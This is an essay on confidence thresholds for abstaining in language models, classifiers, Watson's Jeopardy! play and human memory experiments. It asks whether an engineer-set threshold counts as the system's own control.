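# Whether a Confidence Threshold Set by Engineers Is a System's Own Control

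## Confidence, thresholds and the question of whose control it is

A system with a confidence threshold answers a question only when its estimated probability of being right is above a set level, and otherwise declines. Many AI systems have such a threshold, because a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. The sensible level depends on the use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. People hold back similarly. A witness who feels unsure of a detail can leave it out, and a student whose exam deducts marks for errors leaves some questions blank.

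An AI system's confidence threshold can come from an engineer who types a number into a file, from training that leaves the model disposed to decline when it is unsure, or from a prompt that states the penalty for a wrong answer. In each case one can say that the system controls what it answers, but it is much less clear whether that control is the system's own in the way a person's caution is the person's own.

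### Two stages, and two ways to fail at them

On the usual picture, a system first forms an answer and a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. It then answers if its confidence passes the threshold and abstains otherwise. Psychologists developed this account for human memory. In *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe a person who retrieves the best available candidate answer, assesses how likely it is to be correct, and volunteers it only if that probability passes a threshold, which psychologists call a criterion. The criterion depends on what the person stands to gain from a correct answer and lose from a wrong one.

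Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, apply the same two-stage division to language models. They add a parameter for how sharply a model switches between abstaining and answering, since a model near its threshold may answer one question and decline the next at the same confidence. The threshold is then the confidence at which answering and abstaining are equally likely. They use the two stages to describe what a model computes and make no claim about how the network carries it out. A system can therefore have a threshold in this sense without storing it as a number.

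The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They split cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an action at the object level. Control brings back no information about the object level, so a system that has it still needs a separate monitoring component.

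Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. A chatbot that prints "60% sure" under an answer it would also have given at 10% works the same way. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on this framework, describes the reverse failure, a blanket policy that ignores which outputs are correct, as when a model declines every medical question. A confidence threshold needs monitoring to guide control. Goldsmith and Koriat call the strength of this link control sensitivity, and they treat it as something to measure in each person, since people may not always act on their confidence.

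How useful a threshold is depends on the calibration and discrimination of the confidence scores. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual rates of being correct. If it is perfect, 60% of the answers given a confidence of 0.6 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence can be good on one measure and poor on the other. For example, someone who knows that half of their answers are right, and assigns 0.5 to every one, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

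Goldsmith and Koriat simulated how a confidence threshold affects a person half of whose candidate answers are correct. With no discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, raising the threshold reduces the number of answers given, but only half of those are still correct. With perfect discrimination, any threshold above zero removes all the errors and keeps all the correct answers. In the ordinary case, between these extremes, a stricter threshold raises accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of questions answered.

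They also mention an odd case in which every correct answer gets a confidence of 0.41 and every wrong one 0.40. Discrimination is perfect there, but calibration is very poor. A threshold of 0.8 would make this system withhold every answer, while one of 0.405 would make it withhold only the wrong ones. So a threshold has meaning only relative to the confidence scale. Engineers can correct the scale. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, rescaled their models' raw confidences to match observed accuracy without changing the ranking of the answers. But an engineer could get the same decisions by moving the threshold instead, so calling one number in a system "the" threshold can mislead.

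### From payoffs to a threshold

If the payoffs are known, the best threshold follows from them by short arithmetic. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points. If the answer is correct with probability p, then answering brings on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and abstaining brings 0. Answering is the better choice when p − (1 − p)L > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

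p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average (0.9 − 0.4), one with a 70% chance loses 0.5 (0.7 − 1.2), and one with an 80% chance averages zero. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses this derivation to check whether a model's decisions fit the confidence it states.

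Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, and guessing always gives a better expected score than not answering. Most tests of language models are scored this way, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is part of the reason models guess. The penalty has to rise steeply as the threshold approaches 1. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.9 requires 9 points, and 0.99 requires 99.

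One can also reward silence and leave errors unpunished. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention t, and a wrong answer 0. Answering now brings p on average and abstaining brings t, so answering pays when p > t. This is the earlier rule on a different scale. Subtract t from each of the three scores and divide by 1 − t, and they become 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Neither step alters which choice has the higher average. The two schemes therefore match when

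L = t / (1 − t),

and 80% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to a penalty of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version with credit for abstaining, because its incentives are easier to grasp.

The derivation applies to an answerer that wants the highest expected score and whose confidence, p, is well calibrated. With a penalty of 4, a system that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is just over 0.8 loses an average of one point on each of those answers, even though it applies the rule correctly. The derivation doesn't imply that the answerer calculates L/(1 + L). A person told about the penalty may simply become more careful.

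### Four question-answerers

Suppose four question-answerers take the same quiz. Their confidences are well calibrated and agree on every question, and all four answer only above 0.8.

System A is a language model inside an ordinary computer program. The model supplies an answer and a confidence. The program reads a hand-set threshold of 0.8 from a configuration file, passes the answer on if the confidence is higher, and otherwise prints "I don't know".

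Model B's developers trained it with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −4 for wrong answers. Its threshold is a disposition it acquired in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that a model which maximises expected reward under such a scheme answers when its confidence is above the corresponding threshold and abstains when it is below, and that nothing outside the model then has to compare a confidence score with a number.

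Model C never trained under this penalty and has an instructed threshold. Its prompt gives the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and 4 points off for a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a sentence like this to test questions. Their sample sentence also states the threshold, whereas C must work out from the scoring alone that it should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8.

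D is a person. An experimenter reads D the same scoring rule, much as in the experiments with bonuses and penalties that Goldsmith and Koriat review.

The assumption that C obeys a stated threshold is generous for small models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) stated thresholds to twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold's value. Four frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, so C idealises behaviour that some models show.

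The four give the same answers and decline the same questions by construction, so a reader could not tell from a transcript of the quiz which was which. Any difference in whose control it is must lie in how the decisions come about or in what would have happened under other conditions.

### Where, from where, and changeable by whom

"Is the control its own?" combines three questions: where the comparison takes place (location), where the threshold's value came from (origin), and who or what can change it (power to change). The four cases group differently on each question.

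| Case | Location of the comparison | Origin of 0.8 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, configuration file | In program code around the model | An engineer typed it | An edit to the file |
| B, trained with a penalty of 4 | Within the model | Training, under a penalty the developers chose | Further training |
| C, penalty in the prompt | Within the model | The model's response to the stated payoffs | A different prompt |
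| D, a person | Within the person | The person's response to the stated payoffs | New payoffs, or a change of mind |

Location depends on where one draws the edge of the system, though it looks like the most factual of the three. The comparison happens outside "A" if "A" means the language model, but inside it if "A" means the model and the program together. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026), a position paper, allows the regulation to be internal to a model, supplied by scaffolding around it, or spread over tools, users and organisations. Kumaran and colleagues are stricter. They distinguish thresholds that researchers apply to a model's confidence afterwards from the model's own use of that confidence, and only the latter answers their question.

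Location alone probably cannot settle whose control a threshold is. If an engineer adjusted A's network by hand so that "I don't know" won whenever confidence was below 0.8, and then deleted the configuration file, the comparison would happen inside the model. Few people would then call the control the model's own, since the same engineer would have picked the same number for the same reason. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a controller outside the model takes the model's self-assessments and uses a learned rule to decide whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts. Where the comparison happens and where its rule came from are therefore separate questions.

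D's threshold has much the same origin as the others at the first step, the choice of penalty. Someone other than the answerer chose the penalty of 4 in B, C and D, and A's engineer may have started from the same penalty and done the division in advance. Yet Goldsmith and Koriat describe the criterion as "set by each participant", in experiments where the experimenters fixed the payoffs. If outside payoffs were enough to make a threshold someone else's, D's would be someone else's too. A more promising difference is who or what derives the threshold from the penalty. D does this during the quiz, and so, by stipulation, does C, whereas A's engineer did it beforehand.

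A change in costs shows who has the power to change the threshold. Suppose the penalty rises to 9 halfway through the quiz, so that the best threshold becomes 0.9. C and D move to it once informed. A keeps answering at 0.85 until somebody edits the file, and B does the same until somebody retrains it. By this criterion B belongs with A, although by location it belongs with D. The person can also decide that the points are not worth caring about and guess, an option the set-up does not mention.

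Outside causes can move a human threshold too. Nelson and Narens report that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers in recall tests without changing their chance of correct recall, and they interpret this as an effect on the threshold for giving an answer. At high altitude on Mount Everest, wrong answers became rarer, again with no change in correct recall. Neither the drug nor the altitude gave anybody a reason to be bolder or more careful. Outside causes can shift the threshold in all four cases, so this cannot be what disqualifies A.

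### The trouble with one line of code

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, and on some accounts a system has it only if its monitoring guides its control. The position paper on self-governance defines it by whether information about a system's own states and outputs is organised to regulate what the system does later. There is good reason for this requirement, because a model can learn to print confidence percentages that affect nothing, and these are weak evidence that it checks itself at all.

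A passes this test because its confidence is information about its own output and determines whether the answer goes out. A single line of code does all the regulating, by having the system answer if its confidence exceeds 0.8 and decline otherwise. Without that line, the system would no longer be metacognitive by this definition. One line of code seems too little to give a system a capacity that psychologists study as a skill, with its own development in childhood and its own ways of going wrong.

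One response is to accept the result, in which case metacognition in the functional sense would be common and easy to build, and the interesting differences would be of degree, such as how good the monitoring is and how many kinds of decision it guides. The other response is to require more than a link between monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens already require the meta-level to hold a model of the object level, and a single number per question is a very simple model. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, connect the rise of the field with a move away from behaviourism, the view that stimuli drive what people do, towards the view that people have some control over their own thinking and direct it to goals. Anyone who holds that richer idea will think A is a poor example of metacognition, but will then have to say what D has that A lacks, and whether B or C has it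 too.

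## How engineers set a threshold

An engineer may have chosen System A's threshold of 0.8 by intuition. A more careful engineer starts with a finished model and a set of questions with known answers, records the model's confidence on each question, and corrects the confidence scale. The engineer then decides how many errors are acceptable for the application and finds a cut-off that meets that limit. A few lines of code outside the model compare each new confidence score with the cut-off. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change during this process.

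### Correcting the scale and picking a cut-off

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) applied the whole procedure to eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. A cut-off of 80 on the raw scores would have accepted most answers, whether right or wrong.

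The usual repair works on the log-odds of a confidence c, which is log(c / (1 − c)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T. Engineers choose T on labelled data to bring confidence as close as possible to accuracy, and Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 separate questions for this. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so no value of T can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, temperature scaling cannot calibrate it. Platt scaling also adds a constant:

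new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

On school science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.687 for the smallest Gemma 3 model in Shen's study. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Neither method changes the ranking of the answers (as long as a is positive), so neither improves discrimination.

Platt scaling needs more data than temperature scaling because it has two numbers to fit instead of one. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends starting with a temperature, which works with ten labelled items per group, and found Platt scaling better from about 40 items per group. An engineer can write the fitted temperature into the model's own configuration, so the code that later uses the confidences doesn't have to handle it.

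Suppose that after recalibration ten test answers look like this:

| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers eight of ten questions and gets six right, so coverage is 80% and accuracy is 75%. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers five and gets four right, so coverage is 50% and accuracy is 80%. The stricter threshold avoids one error but loses two correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the stricter threshold scores worse (3 points instead of 4). If an error loses four points, it scores better (0 instead of −2).

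### Chow's rule and selective classification

The theory is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. The system should reject the input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, and the relative costs of errors and rejections determine that threshold. With a cost of 1 for an error, ε for a rejection and nothing for a correct answer, the system should answer when

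p > 1 − ε.

If a correct answer has a cost of 0 and an error has a cost of 1, the best confidence threshold is 1 minus the rejection cost, so a rejection cost of 0.2 gives the familiar threshold of 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this rule is no longer the best one when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Engineers often can't quantify how bad it is for a system to reject an input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. Engineers can instead fix an error rate and maximize coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) had already formulated the problem this way. It defines risk as the average loss on accepted inputs.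 The achievable combinations of risk and coverage form a curve, which runs from a system that answers every input to one that answers as many as it can without error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this idea to trained image classifiers. Their algorithm sorts labelled images by confidence and searches for a threshold that, with 99.9% probability, keeps the error rate below a limit set by the user. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time without a threshold. With a limit of 1%, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

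*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that setting a rejection cost, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage leads to the same form of rule. The system accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects those above it, and it may have to choose at random whether to accept inputs exactly at the cut-off.

The cut-offs can differ, however. With a penalty for each error, every answer has to be worth giving on its own. A limit on the error rate applies to the average, so very safe answers can offset doubtful ones. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 satisfies an error limit of 25%, even though the answer at 0.55 has an estimated 45% chance of being wrong. In Shen's study, an error limit of 20% gave the largest Qwen2.5 model a threshold of 0.702 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model answered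 44% of the questions and was wrong on 14% of those. The payoff formula would give the same threshold if an error were judged 2.4 times as bad as a correct answer is good, but a threshold set from an error limit doesn't imply that anyone made that judgment.

### Guarantees on the error rate

A search through test data tends to find a threshold that did well on those data partly by chance. In the example, the system gives three answers at a threshold of 0.85, and all three are correct. But a system with a true error rate of 63% would get three in a row right about 5% of the time.

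Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, account for uncertainty in the measured error rate when they choose a threshold. They leave the model unchanged and run it on labelled questions. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted answers and the errors among them, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound within the user's limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none.

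One of their two bounds, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which so few errors would turn up only with a small probability δ. With n accepted answers and no errors, the bound b satisfies

(1 − b)^n = δ.

For an error limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so engineers divide δ by the number of candidates. With twenty candidates, each threshold needs at least 57 accepted answers without an error.

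With probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate is within the limit. This guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. The experiments tested a less cautious procedure than the one in the proof, because they used the undivided δ. The justification given was that the error rate changes almost monotonically with the threshold.

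Qwen2.5-7B got 21% of the questions wrong on a commonsense test. With a 10% limit on the error rate, it answered 77% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. For Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, the method found a threshold for a 5% limit in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to all the splits together, including those where no threshold was found, and not to the successful ones alone.

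It is easy to make a mistake when proving that a threshold controls the error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to an earlier method, which picks the loosest threshold that passes a test on the calibration data. Loosening the threshold admits more answers, and the test result improves with each correct one and worsens with each error, so a looser threshold can pass by luck even when a stricter one fails. The paper's corrected method starts from a threshold with a known safety margin and uses the calibration data to loosen it only enough to admit a limited number of additional answers.

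Even a valid guarantee holds only for one model on one kind of question. Shen could certify a threshold for a 20% error limit in three of 22 combinations of model and test, and in none for a 10% limit. When he applied five models' thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA without recalibration, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, and the code would have kept applying the old thresholds.

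### A guess, a search and a formula

Hand-set thresholds differ in when the number was chosen and how carefully. At one end is a constant that nobody chose for the task. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, a two-class classifier predicts the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, warns that this default is a poor choice for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours would want a much lower value, because a missed cancer does far more harm than another test. These thresholds are used to pick between two labels, while System A's is used to pick between answering and abstaining, but the comparison with the threshold is the same.

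An engineer can also have the library try different thresholds on held-out data and keep the one that scores best on a chosen measure. In the guide's example, an insurance company's own measure of gains and losses leads to a threshold of about 0.02. The search doesn't change the model's probabilities.

Third, engineers can write a formula that the program uses to compute the threshold while it runs. IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had such a formula for the end of the game. In *Jeopardy!* the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how Watson decided when to buzz.

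For most of the game the threshold was a constant near 50%. With equal gains and losses, this value maximises the expected score, but the team had no analysis showing that it was best for winning. Their later calculations for human players pointed lower, because silence also has a cost when the opponents may score. Let G be the gain in a player's chance of winning from a correct answer, and N the change from staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs G and also leaves the clue to the opponents, for a total change of N − G. Buzzing with confidence c is better than silence when

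cG + (1 − c)(N − G) > N, which gives c > G / (2G − N).

For a high-value clue early in the game, Watson's engineers estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which puts the threshold at about 0.44. They still considered 50% prudent because Watson was slightly overconfident in that range and its wrong answers often helped opponents find the right one.

When five or fewer clues remained before the final round, the program calculated a new threshold. It simulated the rest of the game many times from each possible outcome of the current clue and estimated Watson's chance of winning. It had to start before the question-answering component returned a confidence, so it calculated, for each confidence from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whether to buzz.

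The threshold could change abruptly with the score. On a last clue worth $2,000, with opponents at $13,000 and $6,600, Watson's threshold was 0.12 if its score was just below $13,000 and 0.65 if it was just above. A correct answer would take Watson into the lead from just below, but if it was already ahead, a wrong answer would lose it the lead. In one practice game the threshold fell to zero. Watson had $28,000, its nearest opponent had $13,500, and the last clue was worth $800. Players can at most double their scores in the final round, so a leader with more than twice the next score has already won. A wrong answer would have left Watson at $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. Guessing carried no risk, because the opponent needed a correct answer to stay in the game whether Watson answered wrongly or didn't answer.

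### A real cause, without the costs

If the threshold was a guess, perhaps no one ever calculated the costs of errors and silence. The insurer's costs were used only in the search for a threshold, and the deployed system keeps only the result, 0.02. Watson's program, by contrast, represents the scores and the chance of winning when it makes a decision. But the component that supplied the confidence was not involved in that calculation, and the team chose what counted as success. In the practice games the program maximised the chance of finishing first. For the televised match the team changed this to the chance of finishing first plus half the chance of finishing second. In all these cases, comparing the confidence with the threshold affects behaviour, but the model that produces the confidence does not represent the costs that justify the threshold. One alternative is to train the model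 itself to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares this with selecting the model's answers from outside.

There is still a good case for calling a hand-set threshold the system's control. One of Shen's examples is a legal question about domestic violence. The model's stated confidence was 90%, but recalibration lowered it to 0.696. Because the threshold was 0.702, the system passed the question to a human. The model's answer was wrong, and the system would have given it if the threshold had been 0.69 or the confidence slightly higher. No engineer intervened in the decision. The comparison between confidence and threshold is a real cause of what the whole system does, and unlike a limit on reply length, it takes account of whether an answer is likely to be correct. That makes it the right kind of cause for control.

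This argument works only if "the system" is taken to include the code around the model. It also explains only why the system declined the question given a threshold of 0.702. Explaining the threshold itself requires the 20% error limit, which a person chose and which the code making the comparison never uses. Geifman and El-Yaniv call knowing what you don't know "a rudimentary kind of self-awareness", but the user of the ideal classifier they describe sets its error rate with a dial.

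## How payoffs and instructions shape human thresholds

An engineer who knows the penalties for errors can write the matching threshold into a program, but a psychologist can only tell people the penalties and infer their threshold from which questions they answer.

### One shekel or ten

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a general-knowledge test of 60 questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half the students wrote down their own answers (recall), and the others chose from five options (recognition). Everyone took the test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was correct. The second time, they could leave questions blank and played for money.

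A correct answer earned 1 shekel, about 50 cents at the time, and a blank earned nothing. A wrong answer cost one group 1 shekel and the other group 10. The best thresholds for these payoffs are 0.50 and 0.91.

The students never stated a threshold, so Koriat and Goldsmith estimated one for each of them. They tested every confidence value a student had used as a possible threshold, counting the answers the student gave at or above that value and the answers the student withheld below it. The value with the highest total became the estimate. Suppose a student gives every answer rated 0.8 or higher, withholds every answer rated 0.5 or lower, and never uses a rating in between. A threshold of 0.6 would have led to the same decisions, but the method returns 0.8, so each estimate is an upper bound on the student's threshold.

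| Test and penalty | Best threshold | Estimated threshold | Decisions predicted | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 1 shekel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93% | 76% |
| Recall, 10 shekels | 0.91 | 0.80 | 95% | 88% |
| Recognition, 1 shekel | 0.50 | 0.71 | 88% | 84% |
| Recognition, 10 shekels | 0.91 | 0.88 | 92% | 91% |

Across both kinds of test, the estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one, and a simple threshold rule predicted 92% of the decisions. The large penalty clearly made students more cautious, but the averages differed by only 0.23, while the thresholds that maximize the expected payoff, 0.50 and 0.91, differ by 0.41. Since the estimates are upper bounds, the true thresholds with the large penalty may have been even further below 0.91, and some of the excess over 0.50 with the small penalty may come from the method.

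Some of the boldness under the large penalty may have been sensible, because the experimenters had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. A student who reached the last question with winnings of 4 shekels could lose only those 4, which makes the best threshold 4/5 rather than 10/11. The groups also differed in more than the penalty. The large-penalty group had more money at stake because the experimenters counted all of its answers, but only 15 randomly chosen questions for the other students.

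The 92% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because 58% of the ratings in the recall test were either "certainly wrong" or "certainly right". Any threshold between 0 and 1 makes the same predictions for those answers, so only the ratings in between are useful for comparing thresholds.

Still, the students relied heavily on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In the recall test, confidence correlated at 0.97 with the decision to answer but at 0.87 with being right. In the recognition test, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.68. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding.

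An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists imposed an even larger penalty. Participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer (Goldsmith and Koriat, 1999, *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Reporting*). Accuracy rose to 90% in recall and 93% in recognition, from about 77% in both when a wrong answer cost as much as a correct one earned. A quarter of the participants made no mistakes, and the rest lost everything they had won.

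### Questions that fool people

Many people, when asked for the capital of Australia, confidently say Sydney. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed 30 deceptive questions of this kind with 30 standard ones and 30 that rarely bring any answer to mind. Thirty students took the test with and without the option of leaving blanks. With that option, they gained 1 shekel for each correct answer and lost 1 for each wrong one.

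The students' confidence accounted for 64% of the variation in whether they were right on the standard questions, but only 3% on the deceptive ones. Yet their estimated thresholds were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.63. When they could choose which questions to answer, 75% of their answers were correct on the standard questions and only 21% on the deceptive ones. They needed 50% to break even, so they lost money by answering the deceptive questions.

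Nothing marked a question as deceptive, so the students could do little but compare their confidence with a threshold much as before, even though that confidence was now almost useless. Something similar happened when Shen applied thresholds set on science questions to questions about common misconceptions. So continuing to apply a threshold to a bad signal doesn't by itself distinguish an engineer's code from a person.

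The order of the two rounds also mattered. Students who had first answered every question had an average threshold of 0.75 in the round that allowed blanks, against 0.56 for those who began with that round. Most of the difference came from the deceptive questions, where the averages were 0.79 and 0.47. The payoffs were identical for both groups, so they can't explain the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that having to answer every question first makes people somewhat more selective afterwards. The mix of questions may also influence thresholds. Arnold, Graham and Hollingworth-Hughes, in *What's context got to do with it*, report that the relative difficulty of the questions affects both people's metacognition and their scores on tests with a penalty.

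### Learning a threshold from results

In both experiments, the students heard the payoffs and then had one attempt. People might come closer to the best threshold if they could see how their decisions turned out.

In *No special K!* (2007), Higham used questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and deducted either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. The best confidence thresholds for answering under these penalties are 0.20 and 0.80. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, so under the smaller penalty it neither gains nor loses points on average, and anyone who can rule out even one option should answer.

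In the second of his two experiments, Higham told some participants whether their answers were right. Their estimated threshold was lower than that of participants without feedback, but it isn't clear that they had become bolder. Higham thinks it more likely that they attached lower numbers to the same feelings of certainty and went on deciding as before. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, finds it plausible that the feedback actually made people less confident, and that they relaxed their threshold so they could still answer a reasonable number of questions. The study didn't collect all the data needed to decide between these explanations. Psychologists have to infer the confidence scale and the threshold together from the same few decisions, while an engineer can read both from a program.

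Real exams give people more practice. Higham and Arnold (2007), in *How many questions should I answer*, followed students through three exams in an introductory psychology course. The students answered every question but marked each answer as either one that should count or a guess that should not. They got their papers back with the correct answers and their scores. To maximise their scores, they should have marked 10% of their answers as guesses on average, but they marked 25%. The gap stayed almost constant over the three exams.

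Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, note that these exams gave a small bonus for correct answers marked as guesses, which may have encouraged caution. They removed the bonus and ran three laboratory experiments with general-knowledge questions. On true/false questions, participants held back 32% of their answers when 12% would have been best. The figures were 24% and 10% on questions with two options, and 27% and 9% on questions with four.

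After each test in the first two experiments, the researchers told participants how many answers they should have held back, and had them re-sort their answers to match without changing any of them. Re-sorting raised scores from 43% to 48% of the maximum on true/false questions and from 54% to 61% on two-option questions. But on the next test the participants were as cautious as before, even when the researchers had shown them the score they could have had.

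The participants' threshold was too high, but their monitoring was good enough that they could tell fairly well which answers to add. In the two-option experiment, 57% of the answers they first held back were correct. Since the penalty for an error equaled the reward for a correct answer, those answers were worth giving on average. After the re-sorting, only 41% of the answers still held back were correct.

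The third experiment had more success. After participants had finished the second test, the researchers told one group how many answers they should have held back on the first, and had them re-sort their answers to the second test to match that number. On the third test, with no further guidance, this group held back fewer answers than before, though still too many. A control group didn't change. One possible reason is that people given advice based on an earlier test realized they were too cautious in general. Arnold and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively because the experiments also differed in other ways.

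The advice was limited because it told people how many answers to hold back instead of giving them a confidence threshold. Arnold and colleagues calculate the best number from the penalty, the share of questions a person gets right, and how well the person separates right answers from wrong ones. In one of their examples, with two options and a penalty of 1 point, someone who gets half the questions right should hold back 50% of the answers, while someone who is equally good at telling right from wrong but gets 85% right should hold back only 5%. The best confidence threshold is 0.5 for both. A person who memorises the number from one test may therefore hold back too many answers on an easier test or too few on a harder one.

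Arnold and colleagues suggest that people are so cautious because they try to limit the share of their errors that they submit. In the true/false experiment, the re-sorting raised the share of correct answers that counted by 16 percentage points and the share of errors that counted by 28. This still raised scores, because the participants had more correct answers than errors. But a person who hates to commit to a mistake may not think the extra points are worth the extra errors. Such a person's threshold would be too high for the experimenter's payoffs but about right for their own. Researchers can't distinguish this from poor judgement using test scores alone.

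### Why the control seems to be the participants' own

Koriat and Goldsmith speak of "subject control" over memory reports, although they chose the payoffs themselves. Goldsmith and Koriat also write that it is the rememberer "who ultimately decides" whether to answer, in contrast to tests on which people have to answer everything. The participants have control in the sense that the experimenter leaves each decision to them. But System A's engineer doesn't intervene in individual answers either. We would need a further reason to say that the participants' control is their own in some stronger sense. Possible reasons are that they understood the rule, could have ignored it, could explain what they did, or could apply it to a new task.

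There is reasonable evidence that the students understood the rule. None of the 71 students in the experiment had practised under either penalty, so the instructions themselves must have made one group more careful than the other. But the students needed to grasp only that mistakes were heavily penalised. We would expect people who grasp that and don't do the arithmetic to move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Each student also faced only one penalty, so the experiment compares groups and doesn't show any one person changing a threshold. Outside the laboratory, people can misread a rule altogether. *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026), a blog post on statistics, describes how test-takers mistook the SAT's quarter-point deduction for a penalty for guessing.

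None of these researchers tested whether participants could have ignored the payoffs, which they could have done by giving some people a good reason to disregard the money. The closest evidence comes from the participants who went back to their old caution after the researchers had made them re-sort their answers. They were evidently not bound by what they had just heard. But this doesn't show that they decided to set a rule aside, because falling back into a habit is not such a decision, and a faulty program also fails to follow its instructions.

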